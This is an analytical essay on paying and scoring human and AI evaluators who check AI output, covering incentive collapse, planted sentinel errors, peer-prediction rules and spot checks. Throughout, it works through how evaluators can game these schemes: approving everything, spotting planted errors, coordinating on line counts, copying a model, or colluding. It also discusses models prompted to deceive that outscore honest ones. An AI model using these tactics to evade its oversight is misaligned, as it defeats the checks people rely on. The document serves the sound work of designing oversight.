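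The targeted bonus looks better, especially on photographs where people tend to beat the AI, but the evidence about accuracy is weaker than the paper's p-values suggest. The overall differences in accuracy are only about 0.1 standard deviations, which would normally be well within chance for groups of 60, and the way the tests weight participants may have exaggerated their precision. The fall in acceptance is more than 1.3 standard deviations, which is large enough to be convincing despite the weighting problem.

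### Why accuracy pay becomes expensive

Paying only for correct results avoids the need to know who worked independently. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School showed that this becomes very expensive as AI improves, a problem they called the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a company may rationally respond by dropping human checking or by choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

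Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, the AI's output is wrong with probability p. The evaluator chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, at a cost c(e) that the designer cannot observe. The evaluator finds and corrects a wrong output with probability q(e) and leaves a correct output alone. The final output is therefore correct with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)), which effort hardly changes when p is small.

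Suppose q(e) = e, the cost is e²/2, and the evaluator earns R points for each function that ends up correct. Its expected payoff is

R(1 − p + pe) − e²/2.

The slope with respect to e is Rp − e, so the evaluator does best with e = Rp. To get an effort of 0.5, the designer must set R = 5 when p = 0.1, and R = 50 when p = 0.01. That effort costs the evaluator only 0.125 points, and almost all of the pay is for functions the AI got right without help.

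Yin and colleagues prove two theorems about this:

- **Linear rules.** If pay is linear in the number of correct outputs and the evaluator cares only about average pay, then sustaining effort above any fixed positive level requires expected pay of at least C/p. The constant C depends on the level of effort.
- **Any accuracy-based rule.** If pay depends only on which outputs are correct, and never falls when another output is correct, expected pay must still grow without limit as p approaches zero. For the same kind of evaluator, it grows at least in proportion to log(1/p).

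The second bound is much weaker. When p falls from 0.1 to 0.001, 1/p becomes 100 times larger but log(1/p) only 3 times larger.

Both theorems still apply when the designer checks work at random. If the designer checks one function in ten and pays ten times as much for those, the evaluator has the same average incentive as before, because effort still matters only on the rare functions that the AI got wrong. The same is true of golden questions drawn from ordinary work. Paying evaluators for agreeing with each other doesn't help either. Yin and colleagues treat the other evaluators' verdicts as random variation added to a reward for correctness, and two evaluators who accept everything will always agree.

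Both theorems depend heavily on the assumption that pay is never negative. Suppose p = 0.01 and the designer pays 0.375 points per function but fines the evaluator 50 points for each one that ends up incorrect. The fine creates the same incentive as a reward of 50 points, so the evaluator again chooses an effort of 0.5. The fines average 0.25 points per function, which leaves 0.125, exactly enough to cover the effort. This avoids the very high expected pay, but few people would take a job with a fine 133 times the fee.

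The proof of the second theorem also requires a single payment rule to work for every value of p. A designer who knows p, and can use larger batches as errors become rarer, can get the same effort for much less pay. At p = 0.01, suppose the evaluator earns 82 points if all 100 functions in a batch end up correct, and nothing otherwise. The evaluator again does best with an effort of about 0.5 and wins the prize 61% of the time, so expected pay is about 0.50 points per function, compared with 49.75 under the linear rule. However, the designer must establish the true label of every function in the batch, and one faulty label can deprive the evaluator of the whole prize. Incentive collapse is therefore a serious problem for ordinary pay per item, but well-designed accuracy-based rules can sometimes avoid it.

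Some evidence suggests that people check less when AI is better. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to review 44 résumés each and randomly varied the quality of the AI advice they received. A summary from the Innovation Growth Lab reports that recruiters with better AI spent less time on applications and judged them less accurately than recruiters with worse AI. This fits the theory, though the recruiters with better AI may simply have trusted it too much.

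### Sentinel tasks

Yin and colleagues propose deliberately adding errors that the designer knows about. With probability ρ, the designer turns an item into a sentinel task by giving the evaluator an incorrect output. The evaluator doesn't know which items are sentinels and earns a bonus b for each one it corrects.

With the same q(e) and cost as before, the expected bonus is ρbe, so the evaluator does best with e = ρb, which doesn't depend on the AI's error rate p. If 5% of the functions are sentinels and the bonus is 10 points, effort is again 0.5, and the expected bonus is 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 points per function.

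| AI error rate | Accuracy pay per function | Sentinel bonus per function | Accuracy pay per natural error caught | Sentinel bonus per natural error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.75 | 0.25 | 95 | 5.3 |
| 0.01 | 49.75 | 0.25 | 9,950 | 53 |
| 0.001 | 499.75 | 0.25 | 999,500 | 526 |

The bonus per function stays constant, but the bonus per natural error (one that the designer didn't plant) still increases tenfold each time the AI becomes ten times more reliable, because there are fewer errors to find. The designer must also cover any base pay and the cost of making the sentinels. At some point, it is better to accept the AI's work unchecked.

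Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates when checking saves time overall for a worker who takes into account all the time lost to errors that get through. If an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to fix and 600 minutes to deal with later if missed, checking saves time only when the error rate is above about 0.85%. The best amount of checking is around 12 minutes per item at an error rate of 10%, but less than a minute at 1%.

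These calculations hold the agent's error rate fixed. An agent that benefits from getting bad work approved may make more errors when evaluators check less, which is part of the verifier's dilemma.

The model also leaves out false alarms, since its evaluator never changes a correct output. In practice, if the verdict is just "approve" or "reject", an evaluator can reject every function without reading it and collect every sentinel bonus. This earns 0.5 points per function with no effort, twice what an evaluator earns by checking honestly with an effort of 0.5. The designer can prevent this by paying the bonus only if the evaluator provides an input on which the function fails.

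### When planted errors are recognisable

Yin and colleagues suggest two main ways to make sentinels. The designer can alter a correct output, for example by changing "less than or equal to" into "less than" in a working function. Such sentinels are easy to make in large numbers but may look artificial. The designer can also reuse old outputs in which the AI made a mistake that somebody corrected. These look natural, but there may not be enough of them. A designer who doesn't control the AI can instead add tasks that the AI is known to fail, but this may make the mix of tasks unrepresentative.

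If evaluators can recognise sentinels, they can save their effort for those. Their effort on an ordinary function depends on how likely they think it is to be a sentinel. If that probability drops from 0.05 to 0.04, effort falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If they are certain that the function is ordinary, they make no effort.

Yin and colleagues reply that recognising a sentinel should usually require checking the output, which is the work the bonus is meant to encourage. They also argue that planted errors don't need to be perfectly natural. In proofreading, for instance, finding a mistake takes much more work than fixing it. Planted mistakes that are easier to fix than natural ones can still encourage careful reading if they are just as hard to find.

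This is a good answer if effort is a single quantity, but an evaluator can check carefully for some kinds of errors and ignore others. If every sentinel contains an altered comparison, an evaluator can earn all the bonuses by checking only comparisons and still approve a date function that treats 2100 as a leap year. Using old mistakes as sentinels only partly solves this, because the collection contains only mistakes that somebody noticed.

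Some kinds of planted error can be harder to catch than others. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The other seven were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and it is unknown how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. But functions can have omissions too, such as a missing check for empty input, and evaluators have no reason to look for them if the designer only alters existing lines.

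The annotators in the experiments by Yin and colleagues were simulations that chose their effort according to the model, so no real person had to find a planted error. The task was to estimate a statistic from data labelled partly by AI, such as approval of Joe Biden's messages after the 2020 election. The method combined sentinels with a rule for choosing which items to send to annotators. It cost about 80% less than the three alternatives to estimate approval with the same precision, and about 70% less in a study of proteins. It still gave more precise estimates than the alternatives when annotators underestimated the sentinel rate by a fifth, or made only 25% to 75% of the expected effort.

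These results show how much the method could save if people behave as the model assumes, but they don't test whether people do. The reported savings may also be overstated. The budget in the published pseudocode includes base pay and the cost of making sentinels but omits the expected bonus, which by the paper's formula is as large as the base pay. If the experiments used the same budget, the 80% saving could be closer to 60%.

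### Skilled and unskilled checkers

Evaluators also differ in how much their effort achieves. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task manually, accept the AI's output unchecked, or check it and redo the task if they find an error. Workers vary in how much effort the task takes them and how reliably they find the AI's errors.

The worker's expected payoff is linear in the share of tasks given to the AI, so the worker normally does best by giving it all of them or none. A small change in the worker or the AI can therefore change the worker's behaviour abruptly. In the paper's default example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%, and success is worth 14 points more to the worker than failure. With these numbers, a programmer who spends effort worth 1 point on writing each function, but is very bad at finding errors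 in other people's code, would write everything. Accepting the AI's code would save 1 point of effort but lose 14 × 0.10 = 1.4 points on average. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, accepting its code loses only 0.7 points, so the programmer accepts everything unchecked. The AI's improvement therefore lowers the share of correct functions from 75% to 70%.

A small improvement in checking ability can also make results worse. When the AI is right 65% of the time and writing a function takes effort worth 1.25 points, a programmer who gets slightly better at checking may switch from writing everything to checking the AI's code. At the point where they switch, the share of correct functions drops from 75% to about 71%. Programmers who are well above that level of checking ability do better with the AI than alone. Checking ability therefore determines who benefits from AI, even among people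 who write code equally well.

Huang and colleagues illustrate how to estimate these abilities with records from one clinician, who examined 38 chest X-rays for 14 conditions. The clinician got every condition right on 17 X-rays when working alone and on 15 with the AI, while the AI alone did so on 14 X-rays. Working with the AI took about a third less time. The clinician caught only 9% of the AI's errors by the model's estimate, but differences of one or two X-rays are too small to establish this.

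One intervention they consider is rewarding visible checking, such as running tests that the employer can see in a log. In their model, this leads more workers to check and reduces the number whose work gets worse with AI. But people can also appear to check without doing so, like the participants who chose to "solve" a photograph and then copied the AI's label.

People may also get worse at checking if they rarely do it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) presents a model in which a better automated checker gives an organisation less reason to keep its staff in practice. In the paper's numerical example, a better checker raises the share of errors caught from 86.8% to 99.3% while it is working. But when it first fails, the staff who relied on it catch only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% for staff who had the worse checker. The paper also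 cites an observational study of colonoscopies, in which the detection rate for precancerous growths in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after clinics introduced AI assistance. Other changes at the clinics could explain some of this decline. If practice does matter, sentinels can also help maintain people's skills by giving them errors to find when the AI makes very few.

### When the evaluator is a model

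A model's effort is the computation it uses, such as for longer reasoning or more tests. The acceptance condition applies to a model if its reward includes a deduction for this computation. Without a deduction, λ is zero and the model has no incentive to save effort, although the developer still pays for the computation.

When the evaluator is a model, the designer can also measure its computation directly, whereas a person's attention is hard to observe. For instance, the designer can require a minimum number of tests. But long reasoning isn't necessarily careful, and rewarding length would encourage padding.

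The theorems' lower bounds on pay matter much less when the evaluator is a model, because points in training cost the developer nothing and can be negative. A fixed model also doesn't lose its skills through lack of practice. The rarity of errors is still a problem because, at p = 0.01, only about 10 functions in a training batch of 1,000 contain an error that careful reading could catch. Multiplying all the rewards by ten doesn't help, because it increases both the benefit of reading and the random variation in rewards tenfold.

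Adding more incorrect functions helps, and this is the part of the sentinel idea that transfers best. Hu and Chong's balanced training data had a similar effect, and some developers plant bugs in code to train critics. Models can also learn to recognise planted errors, so the designer needs to make those errors varied and realistic.

A deployed AI reviewer's effort can depend on what its prompt says about the agent's error rate. Lijo had an AI reviewer check short briefs, each containing nine figures, against company filings. The prompt stated the costs of checking and of letting an error through. When given the true error rate, the reviewer switched abruptly from checking almost nothing to checking everything as that rate increased. When the prompt gave an error rate ten times too low, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief, and wrong figures got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared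 with none when it was given the true rate.

This small experiment used one model, but it suggests that telling an evaluator how reliable the agent is can make the evaluator careless. A designer who uses sentinels at a rate of 0.05 can truthfully tell the evaluator that at least one function in twenty is likely to be broken, however good the agent becomes.

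## What can stand in for a true label that is rarely or never seen?

A sentinel task is useful because the designer knows its output is wrong. For an ordinary function, the designer may have only the reports of several evaluators. Peer prediction is a family of rules that reward each evaluator based on how its reports relate to other evaluators' reports, without using a true label. The simplest such rule rewards evaluators for agreeing, and a small example shows why it fails.

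### Paying for agreement

Suppose 90% of the agent's functions are correct. Two evaluators inspect the same function separately. Each inspection is right 80% of the time, whether the function is correct or broken, and the evaluators' mistakes are independent. Each evaluator reports "bug" or "correct" and earns 1 point if the two reports match.

In this setting, an evaluator is honest if it reports what its inspection found, even when its best guess differs. Inspections correctly find a bug in 8% of functions (0.1 × 0.8) and mistakenly find one in 18% (0.9 × 0.2). An evaluator that finds a bug should therefore still think the function is probably correct (0.18/0.26, or about 69%). The designer wants the finding rather than the best guess, because several separate findings can reveal a broken function even when every evaluator's best guess is "correct".

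We can work out what an evaluator expects its peer to report:

- An evaluator finds a bug with probability 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26.
- Both evaluators find a bug with probability 0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.2² = 0.064 + 0.036 = 0.10.
- If one evaluator finds a bug, the other has found one with probability 0.10/0.26 = 0.385, and has found nothing with probability 0.615.

If its peer is honest, an evaluator that finds a bug earns more on average by reporting "correct" (0.615 points) than by reporting the bug (0.385). When both evaluators reason this way, they approve everything and earn the full point every time.

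### Subtracting chance agreement

The designer can fix this by also comparing the evaluator's report with the peer's report on a different function. The evaluator earns a point if its report matches the peer's on the same function and loses a point if it matches the peer's on the other one. The evaluator learns nothing about the other function from its finding, and the peer reports "bug" there with probability 0.26 and "correct" with probability 0.74.

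The probability that neither evaluator finds a bug is 0.9 × 0.8² + 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.58. Each evaluator finds no bug with probability 0.74, so when one finds none, the probability that its peer also finds none is 0.58/0.74 = 0.784.

| Inspection found | Report | Peer gives the same report on this function | Peer gives the same report on another function | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bug | "Bug" | 0.385 | 0.26 | +0.125 |
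| A bug | "Correct" | 0.615 | 0.74 | −0.125 |
| No bug | "Correct" | 0.784 | 0.74 | +0.044 |
| No bug | "Bug" | 0.216 | 0.26 | −0.044 |

Honest reporting now scores higher on average, whatever the inspection found. Two honest evaluators average 0.26 × 0.125 + 0.74 × 0.044 = 0.065 points per function. Two evaluators that approve everything always match on both functions, so they score 1 − 1 = 0.

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* introduced a correction of this kind for yes-or-no questions. The designer doesn't need to know how many functions are correct or how good the evaluators are, because the reports on other functions provide the baseline. But the rewards are small. If an inspection takes effort worth 0.15 points, the designer must multiply the rewards by just over 2.3 to make inspecting worthwhile.

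### Other ways to use peers' reports

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed the original peer prediction rule in 2005. *A Truth Serum for Large-Scale Evaluations* (Kamble, Marn and colleagues, 2018) explains that the designer turns each report into a prediction of the peer's report and rewards the prediction with a proper scoring rule. In the example, a report of "bug" becomes a prediction that the peer will report a bug with probability 0.385, and a report of "correct" lowers that probability to 0.216. With the Brier reward, an evaluator that finds a bug expects 0.763 points if it reports the bug and 0.735 if it reports "correct".

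The designer can make this conversion only if they know how common bugs are and how reliable the evaluators are. The evaluators also earn more if both always report "correct" (0.953 points each) than if both are honest (0.813 each on average).

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) doesn't require the designer to know these probabilities. Each evaluator reports its own answer and predicts what share of the others will report each answer. Part of the reward is for an accurate prediction. The rest favors answers that turn out to be more common than the evaluators predicted, and equals the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's actual share to the geometric average of its predicted shares.

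Suppose many evaluators inspect the same function. Those that find a bug predict that 38.5% of the others will report one, and the rest predict 21.6%. If the function is broken, 80% report a bug, which is far more than any of them predicted, and each evaluator that reported one earns 0.85 points. If the function is correct, only 20% report a bug, which is slightly below the average prediction, and each of them loses 0.19 points. An evaluator that finds a bug puts the chance that the function is broken at 31%, so it expects to gain 0.13 points by reporting the bug and to lose 0.31 by reporting "correct".

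The square-root rule of Kamble and colleagues gives points only when two evaluators agree, and gives more when agreement on that answer is rarer. If f is the probability that both evaluators report a given answer, agreeing on it earns 1/√f points. In the example, agreeing on "bug" earns 1/√0.10 = 3.16 points and agreeing on "correct" earns 1/√0.58 = 1.31. An evaluator that finds a bug therefore expects 0.385 × 3.16 = 1.22 points if it reports "bug" and 0.615 × 1.31 = 0.81 if it reports "correct".

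The square root makes this work in general. Let P(a, b) be the probability that one evaluator finds a and the other finds b. Reporting a finding a honestly is better than reporting b instead if

P(a, b) ≤ √(P(a, a) × P(b, b)).

In the example, the condition is 0.16 ≤ √(0.10 × 0.58) = 0.24. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality guarantees that it holds whenever the evaluators are interchangeable, meaning that their findings on any given function are independent draws from the same distribution. The designer estimates f from functions the evaluator did not judge, so an evaluator can take part even if it judges only one function.

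Mutual-information rules reward evaluators directly for how strongly their reports depend on each other. One measure, based on total variation, compares the probability of each pair of reports with its probability if the reports were unrelated. Two evaluators with unrelated reports would both report a bug with probability 0.26² = 0.068, while honest ones do so with probability 0.10. The absolute difference is 0.032 for each of the four possible pairs, and half the total is 0.065. Honest evaluators earned the same average reward when we subtracted chance agreement, which is a simple way to estimate this measure.

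These rules rely on the data processing inequality, a theorem implying that an evaluator can't make its report more informative about a peer's report by hiding, randomizing or otherwise distorting its own finding. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, point out that this holds whatever the peer does.

Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, treat a peer's report as a true label that is sometimes wrong, and correct for its errors. Let S₁ be the Brier reward for the evaluator's stated probability if the function is correct, and S₀ the reward if it is incorrect. If the peer is right 80% of the time, the designer pays (0.8S₁ − 0.2S₀)/0.6 when the peer reports "correct" and (0.8S₀ − 0.2S₁)/0.6 when it reports "bug". For a function that is in fact correct, the average reward is

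[0.8(0.8S₁ − 0.2S₀) + 0.2(0.8S₀ − 0.2S₁)]/0.6 = (0.64 − 0.04)S₁/0.6 = S₁.

This is exactly what the designer would have awarded with the true label, but the individual rewards vary more. An evaluator that states 0.9 earns 1.26 or −0.08 points, whereas it would have earned 0.99 or 0.19 with the true label.

The designer can estimate the peer's error rate from the reports alone. In the example, one evaluator reports a bug on 26% of functions, two evaluators both report one on 10%, and three all report one on 5.84%. Only two explanations fit all three numbers. Either 10% of the functions are broken and the evaluators are right 80% of the time, or 90% are broken and they are right 20% of the time. To choose between them, the designer only needs to know whether more than half of the functions are correct. On 14 datasets of human forecasts, Liu, Wang and Chen found that this method estimated forecasters'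 true accuracy better than other peer prediction rules.

| Rule | What the designer needs | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting chance agreement | Several similar functions for each evaluator | Honesty is an equilibrium and pays more than approving everything |
| Original peer prediction | The probabilities of all findings, and how they are related | Honesty is an equilibrium, but others may pay more |
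| Bayesian truth serum | A finding and a prediction from each of a very large number of evaluators, who start from the same beliefs | Honesty is the best-paid equilibrium |
| Square-root rule | Many functions, with at least two interchangeable evaluators for each | Honesty is an equilibrium, and nearly the best-paid one in which all evaluators use the same strategy |
| Mutual information | Enough reports to estimate how they depend on each other | No evaluator can gain by distorting its own finding |
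| Surrogate scoring | Many functions and evaluators, unrelated errors, and whether most functions are correct | Honesty is the best strategy whatever others do, and average rewards match those from true labels |

### Agreeing without reading the code

An equilibrium is uninformative if the evaluators' reports don't depend on their inspections. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, note that every peer prediction rule has such equilibria. If nobody else's report depends on reading the code, no evaluator can gain by reading it. Many later rules are therefore designed so that the honest equilibrium pays evaluators the most.

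That works if the result of an evaluator's inspection is all it could report. But evaluators can see many features of a function without effort, such as its length. Suppose they all report "bug" when the function has an odd number of lines and "correct" when the number is even. Their reports always match, and they give each report half the time, so chance agreement is only 0.5.

| What both evaluators do | Subtracting chance agreement | Square-root rule |
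|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0 | 1.00 |
| Report inspections that are right 80% of the time | 0.065 | 1.08 |
| Report inspections that are always right | 0.18 | 1.26 |
| Report whether the number of lines is odd | 0.50 | 1.41 |

Under both rules, evaluators earn a higher reward by counting lines than by inspecting perfectly. No pair of yes-or-no reports can receive a higher reward than counting lines does, since the maximum under the square-root rule is √2.

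Gao and colleagues prove that for any rule of this type, there are situations in which all evaluators would be better off if they abandoned honesty together. Two features of the code can have values that follow exactly the same statistical pattern across evaluators, even though only one takes effort to observe. A designer who doesn't know these patterns in advance and sees only the reports must reward both equally, so every evaluator prefers to report the effortless one.

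Liu, Wang and Chen avoid the problem by assuming that evaluators' findings are independent given the true label. They acknowledge that no rule can guarantee honesty without access to the true label if evaluators have side information they can use to coordinate.

According to Gao and colleagues, experiments with people give mixed evidence on whether evaluators coordinate like this. Participants reported truthfully in some experiments, but in another they settled on an uninformative equilibrium.

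### Workers who copy a model

People paid to label data can all easily copy an AI model's answers. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) changes the baseline so that workers are rewarded only for agreement that the model's answers don't explain. The designer asks a model to answer the same questions as the workers. The designer then measures how often a worker and a peer agree on the same question, and subtracts how often their answers match across different questions, counting only pairs of questions to which the model gave the same answer. Workers who all copy the model agree about equally often in both comparisons, so they earn close to nothing.

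To test this, Zhang and colleagues took real labels for offensive comments and for preferences between pairs of AI answers, and replaced some of the workers with simulated cheaters. Some cheaters copied a model's answers, while others guessed or usually gave the most common answer. The researchers measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen real worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater.

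On the preference data, with cheats copying GPT-4, the new rule had an average AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.70 for subtracting ordinary chance agreement and 0.65 for plain agreement. The difference was larger for unfavorable mixes of cheats, where a tenth of results fell below 0.77 for the new rule and below 0.43 for ordinary subtraction. On three tasks with offensive comments, the new rule improved the AUC by only 0.01 or 0.02. The simulated cheats used fairly simple strategies, and some of the "real" workers may have been cheating too.

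The method depends on the designer's model being similar to the one that workers copy. After the correction, human workers consistently had more in common with each other than with a model only when the designer used the same model as the cheats. The method also assumes that the designer wants something a model can't provide. If the evaluators are meant to be AI models, the correction could remove much of the signal the designer wants, unless the baseline is a much weaker model.

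### Scoring models by how well their answers predict others

The same ideas can reward an AI for its answers directly. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, have several models answer a question, and a separate model, called the expert, predict one model's answer with and without seeing another's. The reward for a model's answer A when the expert predicts a peer's answer B is

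ln P(B given A) − ln P(B).

An answer gets a higher reward if it helps the expert predict the peer's answer. The idea is that a model that understands a problem can help the expert anticipate both right answers and typical mistakes, while a misleading answer makes prediction harder. If all the models start from the same beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when beliefs differ, as long as there are enough participants and experts and their beliefs are drawn from the same population.

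Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects and withheld the correct answers from the scoring. In the training experiment, four copies of Llama 3.1 8B answered the questions, one of them under instructions to deceive, and an expert model with 135 million parameters scored the answers. The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then retrained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, teaching it to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a model of 135 million or even 7 billion parameters judge the answers directly.

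With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the method also tended to score Llama models with 405 billion parameters above those with 70 billion, and those with 70 billion above those with 8 billion. A model's average score in a subject correlated strongly with its accuracy in that subject for mathematics (0.80), biology (0.82) and physics (0.75). The correlation was close to zero for the humanities (0.02) and negative for general knowledge (−0.56).

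Surprisingly, weaker experts were often better at detecting deception. Peer prediction still worked with experts over 100 times smaller than the models they scored, while direct judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that an expert too weak to solve a problem has to rely on the answer it is shown, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and loses more reward.

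Size doesn't explain everything, though. Across 36 combinations of expert and participant, the honest copy of a model outscored its deceptive copy on 44% to 81% of questions. The highest result came from a 7-billion-parameter expert scoring a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the lowest from a 3-billion-parameter expert scoring one with 7 billion.

### Asking whether two answers share a source

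Robertson and Koyejo apply a mutual-information rule to longer texts. They show a model two texts, such as two summaries, and ask whether both describe the same document. If the model correctly classifies 90% of pairs that do and 80% of pairs that don't, the score is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. Random guessing scores 0. Apart from sampling error, the score can't exceed the amount of information the texts share, as measured by total variation.

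The rule was tested on ten datasets of translations, summaries and peer reviews. For each dataset, models were prompted to follow about 30 strategies, including good ones that preserved the information in the source and bad ones that distorted it or involved little effort. The good strategies scored far higher on average in all ten datasets. When the same model, GPT-4o-mini, instead compared the texts for quality without a reference text, its judgments clearly favored the good strategies in only four datasets and strongly favored the bad ones for peer reviews.

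The rule was less reliable on individual comparisons. Its average AUC for telling a pair of faithful texts from a pair with one problematic text was about 0.73, compared with 0.66 for quality judgments that used reference texts. On peer reviews, the rule's AUC was 0.54, barely better than chance. When Robertson and Koyejo tried a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, on two of the datasets, judging quality against a reference separated the good and bad strategies better than asking about the source. The rule is therefore most attractive when no reference is available.

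Robertson and Koyejo also altered the texts of one dataset in four ways, such as switching the case of letters or inserting repeated patterns. The rule's AUC fell from 0.77 to between 0.71 and 0.76, while quality judgments made with a reference had AUCs between 0.54 and 0.67. None of these changes was designed specifically to defeat the rule. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that a text could score higher by including as many specific details from the source as possible, whether or not they are useful. For example, an evaluator rewarded this way for a code review could copy long passages of the function into its report without checking any of them.

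### Mistakes that models share

So far, the evaluators in the running example have made unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both are copies of the same model. In the extreme case, they are right 80% of the time and always make the same mistakes, so their reports always match. After subtracting chance agreement, each earns 1 − (0.26² + 0.74²) = 0.385 points, more than double the 0.18 that each of two infallible evaluators would earn.

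An evaluator can even lose points by reporting an error that its peers miss. Suppose its peers all overlook leap-year errors but otherwise behave as before. If the evaluator reports that the date function wrongly treats 2100 as a leap year, it can't match its peers, so its expected score is 0 − 0.26 = −0.26 points. Approving the function would earn 1 − 0.74 = 0.26 points. Approval scores higher because the rule rewards the evaluator for predicting its peers' reports, even when they are wrong.

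Some evidence suggests that AI evaluators share blind spots. For example, all of Litvak's AI reviewers missed the same seven planted errors, all of which were omissions. Zhang and colleagues found that two separate answers from the same model remained correlated even after controlling for a third. Their questions were subjective, though, so we can't tell from this correlation how many of the shared answers were mistakes.

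Qiu and colleagues also measured how their scores for individual answers correlated with correctness. The participants were four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
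| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

They attribute the generally low correlations to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no label, but this can't explain why the correlation is negative for the two largest experts, where wrong answers tended to earn more than right ones. Shared mistakes could be part of the reason, since three of the four participants were small models that may have made similar mistakes. That alone wouldn't explain why the smaller experts did better. A designer with a reliable 7-billion-parameter judge would have gotten better results by using it directly on these questions.

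The proportion of deceptive models matters too. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least two of the participants were deceptive. A weaker expert was more robust. Even when most participants were deceptive, a model earned more on average by being honest than by switching to deception on its own. But nobody has proved that the method withstands collusion, which Qiu and colleagues list as an open problem.

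Using a mix of models should reduce shared mistakes, but a designer can't confirm this from the reports alone. Five evaluators that all approve a function might be right, or they might all have overlooked the same bug. The designer needs some true labels to tell which.

### Checking a random sample

A spot check compares a randomly chosen verdict with a trusted label, such as the result of a senior engineer's investigation. The evaluator must report before it learns which functions the engineer will check. For careful work to pay, the reward has to satisfy

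check rate × bonus × accuracy gain ≥ cost of effort.

The accuracy gain is how much more often a careful evaluator matches the trusted label than a careless one. Suppose half of the functions in a batch are broken. A careless evaluator is right 50% of the time and a careful one 80%, so the gain is 0.3. If the engineer checks one function in ten, and inspecting a function takes the evaluator effort worth 0.3 points, we need 0.1 × bonus × 0.3 ≥ 0.3. The bonus for matching the engineer must be at least 10 points. If the engineer checked one function in twenty, the bonus would have to be at least 20 points.

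If 90% of the functions are correct, a reward for matches again favors approving everything. Gao and colleagues use a spot-check reward that subtracts chance agreement with the trusted labels, so approving everything earns nothing on average. Honest reports match the trusted labels 80% of the time, and chance agreement is 0.26 × 0.1 + 0.74 × 0.9 = 0.692. The gain is therefore 0.108, and the bonus must be about 28 points. If only 1% of the functions are broken, the required bonus rises to about 250 points, which is another case of the incentive collapse that sentinel tasks avoid.

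Gao and colleagues show that spot-checking some functions and using peer prediction for the rest can require more true labels than spot-checking some and paying a fixed amount for each unchecked function.

The batch in which half the functions are broken shows why. If the designer also rewards evaluators of unchecked functions with 10 times their agreement above chance, honest evaluators, who agree 68% of the time, earn 10 × (0.68 − 0.5) = 1.8 points for an unchecked function and 10 × 0.3 = 3 for a checked one. Evaluators that all count lines earn 5 points for an unchecked function and, on average, nothing for a checked one. With a check rate of 10%, honest evaluators average 0.3 + 1.62 − 0.3 = 1.62 points after subtracting 0.3 for effort, while those that count lines average 4.5. The designer would have to check more than 56% of the functions to make honesty the equilibrium with the higher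 reward.

With a fixed payment instead, an evaluator's pay doesn't depend on what its peers do. The simple condition above applies, so checking 10% is enough to make honest work its best strategy, even if all its peers count lines. Peer prediction payments raise the required check rate because the spot checks must also outweigh the reward for coordinating. Reducing those payments lowers the rate toward 10%, but never below it.

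Gao and colleagues prove that combining peer prediction with checks requires at least as many checks as using checks alone whenever the coordinated strategy is an equilibrium and would earn more than honesty without checks, even if inspections took no effort. They show this holds for every peer prediction rule they knew of that doesn't need prior knowledge of the probabilities, provided evaluators share an easily observed signal that takes each value equally often.

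The comparison assumes that honesty must be the equilibrium with the highest reward. If honesty only has to be one equilibrium among several, peer prediction may need no checks. That weaker requirement might be acceptable for strangers who can't communicate and have no obvious feature to coordinate on. It seems riskier for copies of one model trained on the same reward, since training can push them all toward the same low-effort signal without any communication. Gao and colleagues also count only the checks, assuming that rewards such as points or grades cost the designer nothing. A company paying people would also have to consider the size of the bonus.

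Another way to reward many evaluators with only a few labels is to arrange the evaluators in layers. The engineer checks only the top layer, and each lower layer is rewarded for agreeing with the one above. Gao and colleagues describe such a system, proposed for students grading each other's work, in which honesty is the only equilibrium if the checks on the top layer are strong enough. But each evaluator has to know which layer it is in. Shared mistakes would also remain a problem in the lower layers, because an evaluator that notices a leap-year error still loses reward by reporting it if the evaluators above it missed the error.

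Under either system, the trusted labels can contain some random errors and still provide an incentive, but they can't correct a mistake that the engineer and the evaluators both make. If the engineer never considers leap years either, the spot checks will reward evaluators for approving the date function.

### Golden questions

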